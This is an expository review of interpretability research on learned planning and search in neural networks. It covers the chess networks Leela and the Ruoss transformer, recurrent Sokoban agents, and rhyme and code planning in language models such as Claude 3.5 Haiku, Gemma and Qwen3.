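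Like AlphaZero, the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combines such a search with a neural network. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses the probabilities to choose which continuations to try and the estimates to evaluate them, and Leela plays the move the search visited most often. The network can also play without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a program using only the move probabilities, with one pass through the network per move, reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. That is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

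### Learning a search engine's answers

One explanation is that the search took place during training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) give a clear example in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took ten million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

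The trained network scores each legal move, and the program plays the highest-scoring one without examining any continuation. The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* discusses two of the team's explanations for the gap. One is that humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape. The other is that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more harshly. The post also objects that strong players commented on the network's games but nobody tested its strength against them. Unlike the puzzle results, the "grandmaster" label therefore depends on which opponents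 the network faced.

The network cannot just be looking up answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data and almost every game soon reaches a new position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer, which means the network stores search results in a form that also works for unfamiliar positions.

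Similarly, the version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that added more than 100 rating points to Leela and helped it to tournament victories over Stockfish. This design too learns to predict what share of its search an engine gave each move. Any of these networks may play a strong move because of what it learned from searches during training, so playing strength alone can't show that the network searches during a pass.

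The phrase "without search" also needs a qualification, because the program of Ruoss and colleagues searches one move deep. It compares about 30 candidate moves by their predicted chance of winning and keeps the best. Leela's move probabilities, by contrast, come from a single pass through its network. Ruoss and colleagues found that Leela solved 88.6% of the puzzles using its move probabilities alone, and 95.9% when it compared every legal move by evaluating the resulting position with its network. The rest of this section is about the single pass.

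### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues set out to show that Leela represents future moves and that these representations affect which move it chooses. They call this look-ahead. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which they would call search. A network could look ahead without searching if, for example, it worked out one promising line and played a safe move whenever that line failed.

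In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only legal reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. A player who judged only the position after the first move would think White was losing a knight.

Leela might still solve many puzzles with rules of thumb, such as a preference for checks. To exclude the easy ones, the team ran 900,000 Lichess puzzles through a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They dropped every puzzle in which that network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one predictable line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

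Filtering makes sacrifices more common. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%, so the averages describe this kind of tactical position better than chess as a whole.

### Future moves inside the network

Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. At the end, the score of a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves on the squares involved, and they trained a probe to find the third move. It gives every square y a score as the possible destination of that move:

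score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

Here h_y is the activations at square y, h_1 is the activations at the destination of the first move, and the matrices U and V and the constant c are learned in training. On puzzles held back from training, the square with the highest score after layer 12 was correct 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer from the position by itself.

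*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied probes to longer puzzles. The probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than on a random network. They could also find the opponent's replies. The evidence that Leela represents future moves is therefore strong for the third move in tactical puzzles and weaker for later moves.

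### From representation to choice

Jenner and colleagues applied activation patching to test whether the network uses this information. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that stopped Leela from choosing the winning move but hardly affected the weak network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the network's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

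At layer 10, overwriting the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the destination of the first move were bound to matter. Among the other 61 squares, overwriting the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. So in the knight sacrifice, the odds Leela gives to moving the knight to g6 depend heavily on what it has computed about h4.

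The team also traced how information moves between these squares. Transformers do this with attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often gave its largest weight to the link from the third move's destination back to the first's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so a large effect from one of them is striking, even if it occurs in a minority of puzzles.

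Other heads follow the way pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked information from leaving that move's destination square, but only through the heads for the piece that made it. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, which suggests that the network computes the piece's possible moves from its future square.

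Cruz found that head L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves, and that its role depends on which moves end on the same square. It is most active when the opponent captures on the square a piece has just reached and the next move goes elsewhere, whether this happens at the start of the line or later. It also matters more when checkmate is near, while another head has a larger effect in other positions. When the first three moves all go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

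The network reuses one mechanism at several distances, which looks more like a general procedure than a memorised list of combinations, but the dependence on captures and checkmates suggests pattern recognition. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot show whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

### An objection from composed problems

In September 2024 a critic argued that Leela might have learned multi-move patterns. One such pattern could require that a rook will be able to reach h4 once a pawn moves. The network would then need information about h4, and patching that square would spoil its choice of move, even without a general method for following a line of play. A network that relied on stored patterns should do worse on unusual positions than one with a general method.

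The critic therefore tested Leela on composed chess problems, whose positions look unlike those in ordinary games. From almost 194,000 problems, the critic kept 1,895 that used normal rules and had only one winning first move. In 1,274 of these, White could force mate in fewer than ten moves. The critic also checked the network's estimate of its winning chances, because if Leela chose the right first move by finding the mate, it should also have predicted a win.

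The network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its estimated chance of winning did not reflect that a mate was available. The estimate was around 40% in mates it solved, however long they were, and around 30% in mates it failed. It also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, and its estimate fell towards zero when White had far fewer pieces, even if it had picked the winning move. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation does not contribute substantially to Leela's strength, but accepted that the results were also consistent with occasional look-ahead.

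Erik Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for the network, which might have picked a natural-looking first move without finding why it wins. The original study had tried to exclude such lucky guesses by dropping puzzles that the weak network could solve. The critic objected that this filter selects positions based on another network's weaknesses. Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

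In the published version of the original study, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions and measured the predicted chance of winning instead of the move probabilities. The results were similar, and disabling L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. So in the filtered puzzles, information about future moves affects Leela's evaluation of the position as well as its choice of move.

The composed problems show that a correct first move is poor evidence of a completed calculation, but they are weaker evidence against look-ahead over a few moves. A mate in five takes nine turns, counting the opponent's, and Cruz found that Leela's look-ahead fades at about seven. Leela's successes in longer problems probably come from something else, so its uncertainty about winning them is expected. The comparison between short and long mates is also hard to interpret because, as the critic noted,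 composers of short problems tend to choose more surprising first moves.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

A network can also compute the right line and play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer by switching off the later layers' contributions and passing the activations to the normal output stage. In a tournament between these shortened networks, ratings rose from 351 for the bare input to 1,117 after layer 11 and 2,268 for the full network.

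The top-ranked move often changed between layers. In one mate-in-two position, it was a capture in the early layers, a check at layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and the correct knight sacrifice in the full network's output. Until the last few layers, the ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking. The network does not seem to refine one early guess gradually, but these changes don't show that it searches either, because there is no evidence that later layers compare their moves with those of earlier layers.

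In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

They repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern. The destination of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, as expected when the correct move starts with a lower probability. Look-ahead in these puzzles raises the probability of the winning move without making it the network's first choice. So whether the network's answer is right or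 wrong does not show whether it looked ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safety. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela plays a quiet move instead. When they altered the activations at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's move, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Its score on a general set of puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

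The same change also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so its effect was not limited to forgotten puzzles. Since puzzles tend to reward attacking moves, making the network more aggressive would help whether or not it had already found the solution. Better evidence for an override is that 63% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the network's last processing step. The training target does not explain these failures, because Leela's search, run on these puzzles with its training settings, gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average.

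Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked for a link between the length of a line and the layers used in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a rating as an input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the computation deeper. For moves in which a knight attacks king and queen at once, the average layer of the attention heads that mattered rose by 0.88. But the shift was similar for mates in one, two and three, after subtracting the shift for another good move in the same position. If higher ratings made the network follow lines further, using one more layer for each step, the longer mates should have shifted more. Maia-3 learned from human moves, so this is only indirect evidence about Leela.

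### Does Leela compare several lines?

Cruz tested this with positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The two lines, A and B, had to use different squares, and neither could depend on a quick checkmate. Of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified. Overwriting the destination of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and the reverse also held. L12H12 carried information back along each line without mixing the two.

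This is good evidence that Leela can represent two lines at once and that each affects the choice, but weaker evidence that the network compares them. Move probabilities add up to one, so anything that weakens B makes A more likely, even if the network evaluates the two lines independently. Ranking scores at the output is the only comparison needed to explain the result, and every network that chooses among options does that.

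Whether that counts as search depends on how much each score reflects the consequences of its move. In Cruz's positions, each first move gets part of its score from its own third move, and the output stage then favours the move with the higher score. This is close to the definition of search used for engines, with two candidate moves and a learned criterion. However, the groups of puzzles contained as few as 36 positions, and the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one clear line. The experiments also don't show that the network compares different replies by the opponent, as a chess engine must. The opponent's replies in these puzzles were predictable, and patching showed no significant direct role for the squares of those replies when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves.

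Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with a large set of simpler components, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a square that a rook defends. For each of the two moves the network ranked highest, they listed the 100 most influential components. On average, the two lists shared only 7% of their components, and less than 2% in positions where the network was confident. Switching off a component strongly affected later components for the same move but barely affected those for the other move.

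Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. The separation is consistent with a search that evaluates each candidate separately, then compares them. But it is also consistent with a collection of heuristics that scores each move separately, especially since Leela's output stage reads different squares for different moves. The overlap alone cannot show how far ahead either set of components looks.

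One of Lin and colleagues' examples suggests that the scores can fail to reflect even the immediate result of a move. White could checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7. When they removed White's own pawn from g2, which has no bearing on the mate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. They traced the earlier low probability to components that gave too much weight to defence. A search that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have played the queen capture with or without the pawn on g2.

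## Sokoban agents: planning found in a recurrent network

The experiments on Leela covered a single pass through a network. A recurrent network keeps a memory between passes, so each pass can continue the work of the last, and a search could run for much longer. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck, and the level can no longer be solved. Most levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on a playable area of eight by eight squares.

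Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban without giving it a planning algorithm or a model of the rules. They called the design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Most later work examines a version with three layers that runs all three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a "tick". The memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers on neighbouring squares.

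After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of unseen levels. A large ResNet, a standard image-processing network without memory, solved 96%. I2A, which has a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves, solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better when given more time. The last sign is the most useful for telling search from a short rule, because extra time doesn't improve an answer that a system looks up.

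### Waiting before the first move

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and made it stand still at the start of each level. The board did not change during the wait, but the network kept updating its memory. With six waiting steps, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. It did slightly worse with longer waits, up to 16 steps, than with six.

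Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where an obvious early push makes the level unsolvable. On levels that the network solved only after waiting, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early, on average, when it didn't wait.

The network also gained time without being made to wait. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs a small penalty. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and making the network wait six steps removed about three quarters of these early ones. Taufeeque and colleagues then replaced each circle of N steps with N steps of standing still. In at least 60% of cases, the network followed the same path for the next 30 steps as it had after walking the circle. The circles therefore seem to matter mostly for the time they take.

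The network's pacing could be a simple habit that training kept because it happened to help, rather than a decision to stop and think. A probe trained to detect from the network's memory whether it was walking in a circle did poorly.

A fixed rule from board to move cannot explain these results, because it would give the same move no matter how long the network saw the board. A rule that works through the board over several steps could explain them, and Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such heuristics. They also found no correlation between the waiting time the network needed on a level and the amount of work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it, so if the network searches, it does so differently from A*.

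Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of time more directly on their own DRC network. They built levels with one box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. With a two-square corridor, the network solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To reach that rate, it needed one waiting step for six squares, two for ten and three for fourteen.

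Each extra step of waiting thus made up for about four more squares of corridor, as expected if information spreads across the board at a steady speed. But spreading along a corridor, as water does, doesn't require comparing alternatives, so behaviour alone could not show whether the network was searching.

### Reading and editing the plan

The network stores 32 numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". The probes were far more accurate than similar ones that saw only the contents of the square, so the network had already worked out much of the answer. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board.

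The arrows became more accurate over 15 extra ticks of waiting. In some examples, they first showed a route through a corridor where the player could not get behind the box to push it, and a longer route replaced it a few ticks later. In others, the arrows for two boxes first led to the same target, and then the arrows for one box changed to lead to a different target.

The network does not seem to store a list of moves. Probes for the move three steps ahead, and for similar quantities, did only a little better than probes given the raw board. Anyone who had looked only for such a list would have concluded that the network had no plan, which is the kind of false negative that NicholasKees and janus warned about.

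To find out whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which the player could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the player took the long route to the boxes in 98.8% of the first set of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of the second. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. Edits to the first layer moved the box as intended in only 56.2% of levels, against 31.5% for random patterns.

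The team kept these edits in place by renewing the "never" marks at every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing their own network partway through a level, it usually dropped the imposed route and followed a better one. They also could not make it push a box into a place where the box would obviously be stuck. So the stored plan guides the moves, but the network keeps revising it to fit the board.

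Changing the board gave a similar result, except that the network did not always use a new shortcut. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network always changed its route when a new wall blocked the planned one. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network used it in three examples but not in two others. They suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for improvements.

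Taufeeque and colleagues considered their probes conclusive evidence of a plan but "very little evidence" of search. They had not found two rival plans in the network's memory at the same time, or any number the network might use to choose between them.

### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network by some of the same researchers, found rival plans by reading the network's memory directly. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction.

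Clearing the memory of the path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference. Some path channels hold moves due within about ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can store two different pushes to be made from the same square at different times.

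The plan grows through kernels, small grids of weights that determine how each square's numbers affect those of its neighbours. If the "right" channel is active on a square with a box, a forward kernel activates the same channel on the next square to the right, where the box would go. A mirror-image kernel works backwards from a target, activating the squares from which a box could arrive. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so routes can turn. Because these kernels are weaker, routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.

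Channels for different directions also suppress one another on the same square. In one test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were visible in the memory after the first tick, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the team cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

### One route extended, blocked and replaced

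The study follows a single plan through a level of 20 by 20 squares. One chain of activity grows forward from the box and another grows backward from the target. The backward chain reaches a junction where it could continue straight or turn. The kernel for straight lines is stronger, so the straight branch suppresses the other. The straight branch then runs into a wall, turns, and soon meets a second wall.

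The network computes a strongly negative number at that second wall. The forward kernels, which normally extend routes from boxes, carry this number back along the chain, where it erases the last few squares and weakens the straight branch at the junction. The other branch, which had been suppressed, then becomes active and grows in the other direction until it meets the chain from the box, completing the route.

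To check this account, the team changed the negative number at the wall to a positive one. The dead end remained, and the network tried to connect the two chains through the wall. The team repeated the test across 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan faded beside a negative number. Changing the sign prevented the fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 49% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

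The mechanism also explains a failure on large boards. Activity fades as a route grows, and the network was trained on small boards, where routes are short. It could not solve one zigzag level on boards larger than 15 by 15, but it solved versions up to 25 by 25 when the team multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2. A table of stored answers for small boards would not extend to larger ones in this way.

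### Candidates, a comparison and a criterion

The network has candidates, since two routes for the same box can be active at once. It also compares them, because the more active direction suppresses the other. The criterion for choosing between them is harder to identify. A route gains activity by connecting a box to a target and loses it by running into a wall, so its activity works roughly as a score. But activity also depends on how straight the route is, and a built-in bias favours "down" over "right" in a tie.

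The score does not include the route's length, although the training reward penalised every step. The team showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and one seven. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first.

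This alone does not disqualify it as a search. Breadth-first search, a textbook method that extends all routes at the same speed, also finds the shortest route without measuring and comparing complete ones, because it stops at the first route to reach the goal.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* concludes that the network is a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. That is a fair conclusion about how it chooses a route for one box, if activity that rises at targets and falls at walls counts as an explicitly represented objective. The evidence is weaker for a whole level, where the network must also decide which box goes to which target and in what order. The network can redirect one of two boxes heading for the same target, which suggests that it evaluates the combined plan to some extent, but nobody has shown it scoring two complete solutions against each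 other.

The network is also an example of a search that is itself a short rule. It searches by repeatedly applying the same small kernels to every square.

The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but the team does not know what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason. The team could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

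### Other networks and other games

The team found the same structures in four more DRC networks trained from different random starting points, so they are not an accident of one training run. But the team warns that networks of other designs, or the same design trained on another game, may learn a different algorithm. DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban because both its memory and the game are grids in which each square mostly affects its neighbours.

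Bush and colleagues made preliminary tests of other designs. A DRC network with one layer and nine ticks per move also had plans that they could read and edit, but five waiting steps let it solve only 0.8% more levels of medium difficulty. With the same wait, a network with nine layers and one tick solved 5.3% more. In a ResNet with 24 blocks, the arrows for boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the player up to about the sixteenth. Editing the arrows changed the ResNet's behaviour too, so a network can refine a plan within a single pass. Nobody has traced the ResNet's weights in the same detail, so it could be refining its plans by a different method.

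*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied similar probes to new recurrent Sokoban agents. A four-layer agent at first had a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the smaller agent caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. This supports the idea that recurrent networks continue a plan from one move to the next, but the study used probes only to read the plans and did not test whether the plans affected behaviour.

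In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether a group of AI agents could rediscover the findings of Bush and colleagues, whose study Chung had co-written. They gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans, without showing them the study or giving them internet access. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings. They did best at reading plans from the network's memory and worse at changing its behaviour by editing those plans, and they missed that it plans from both ends.

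The language models behind these agents may have seen the study during training. But other research systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole result. The exercise shows that others can reach many of the same conclusions from a trained network, but it provides little evidence about different games.

The evidence from a less grid-like task is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only a small area around itself and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. A simple decoder using the network's memory could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

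The decoder predicted the agent's later positions better than chance only when the network had also been trained to report its current position. Even without a plan, an agent's present position and habits can reveal much about where it will be later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not edit the predicted positions to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, so their results don't show that it chooses its path by comparing possible routes.

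## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it learned to do so mainly by predicting the next token of existing text. Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for planning, because the last word of the first line limits which words can end the second, before the model has written any of that line.

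To write the second line of a couplet, a model can plan by choosing the end word first and writing towards it, or improvise by starting with any sensible words and finding a rhyme when it reaches the end. Both methods can produce the same couplet, and neither necessarily involves search. A model could plan around the first rhyme it retrieves, or improvise and still compare several rhymes at the last moment.

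### The rabbit and the habit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, they used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that re-expressed the model's activity as 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word.

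Much of the activity relevant to the rhyme was at the newline, the token that marks the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The team had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and features for meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

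When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer had the comparison that began with "like". The team traced "like" in the original line back to the same "rabbit" features, which had promoted features for comparisons. The features at the line break therefore influenced the words leading up to the last word as well as the last word itself.

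The team also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each token of the prompt in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

This is strong evidence that features at the line break can direct a whole line in Haiku, but it is less certain how often they do. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

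Most of the example lines produced after an injection no longer rhyme. A poem about a bot "named Claude" continued with "who tried to be helpful and green". Nothing rejected "green" after the injection, so if Haiku checks candidate words against the rhyme, it must do so before the injection takes effect. The injected feature acts as a decision already made, so the 70% figure is little evidence of how the model normally makes that decision.

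### Criteria for planning and improvisation

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a test that doesn't depend on rhyme. They split a model's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool similar to a transcoder. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two conditions:

- **Future-token encoding:** the later token is among those the feature promotes most strongly when the researchers read it directly through the model's output stage.
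- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later one, and makes the later one disappear.

If a feature promotes the later token but affects it only at the step just before it appears, the verdict is improvisation. Testing every feature at every position would take too long, so the procedure narrows them down:

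1. Find a small set of features that restores at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token when all the others are switched off. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
2. Keep those that promote a token the model goes on to write, and group the ones that promote the same token from the same place.
3. Subtract each group, let the model rewrite the rest, and check for precursor influence.
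4. In the groups that pass, work backwards to the earliest position where the subtraction still removes the later token.
5. Test the remaining features just before the later token, where improvisation would show up.

The procedure gives no verdict if the later token already appears in the prompt, or if the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

Nainani and colleagues ran the test on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. The instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests, answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both conditions. Features for sounds such as "et" and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined only at the last step to produce "habit". This is roughly what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

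On 60 short programming tasks that the tuned model could solve, the test found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive on the rest. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Features for "1", the index of that element, were already active when the model wrote the comma after the list's name. When the researchers subtracted these features, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

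The base model, without the further training, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. If planning made no difference, all six failures would be on planned tasks only about 1.3% of the time. But the planned tasks may have been harder for other reasons.

The base model often planned too, though less well. In a task that required the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it.

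Nainani and colleagues' criteria for identifying planning features can give false positives. In the formula task, the earliest feature labelled as planning for "2" is on the word "find", near the start of the prompt. The model reads from left to right, so at that point it has not yet read what it must find, and the feature can't be a plan for this formula. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features promote several unrelated tokens, which may be the cause. The test can also miss a plan, for example one that leaves the next token unchanged.

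### Planning one word ahead and one line ahead

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word later (forward planning) and also shapes the words before it so that it fits (backward planning). They argue that reading a future word from a model's activations is not evidence of planning, because a probe could predict the next number from a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting in twos needs no plan.

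The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". Since "a" is more common in English, the two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Setting the model's internal features for "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying the features for the upcoming word by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. These models therefore had part of the mechanism, but it worked unreliably.

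When a Qwen3 model writing a couplet nears the end of the second line, features that represent being near the end of a line make it attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those from another couplet. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%.

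The words leading up to the new rhyme had changed, but they suited it no better than the original words did. When the researchers gave the steered model the original line without its last word, the model was just as likely to finish with the new rhyme. They found forward planning but little backward planning, except in short phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" became active slightly early.

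In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that implicit planning is universal in models with at least one billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 85 lines with one rhyme and over 85 lines with another, then added 1.5 times the difference between the averages to the activations at a single token of the first line. In all 23 open models they tested, doing this at the last word of that line changed the rhyme of the second line.

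In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it ended with "sun and rain" instead. To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Steering at the last word of the first line changes what the model has to rhyme with, and a model would respond to that whether or not it plans ahead. The gap-filling test is more informative, but a model can pass it by choosing the end word only one or two words in advance. After "bathed in golden", for instance, "light" is likely whatever came before. The tests also differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test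 could detect a slight hint in the remaining words, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide such a hint.

### Does the line break carry the plan?

The newline is a better place to look for a plan than the last word of the first line, because a newline has no sound to rhyme with. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

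Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe one token later. They replaced the newline's activations in every layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme 67% of the time. The other 13 models each switched at most 7% of the time, although the probe had predicted the rhyme word in several of them.

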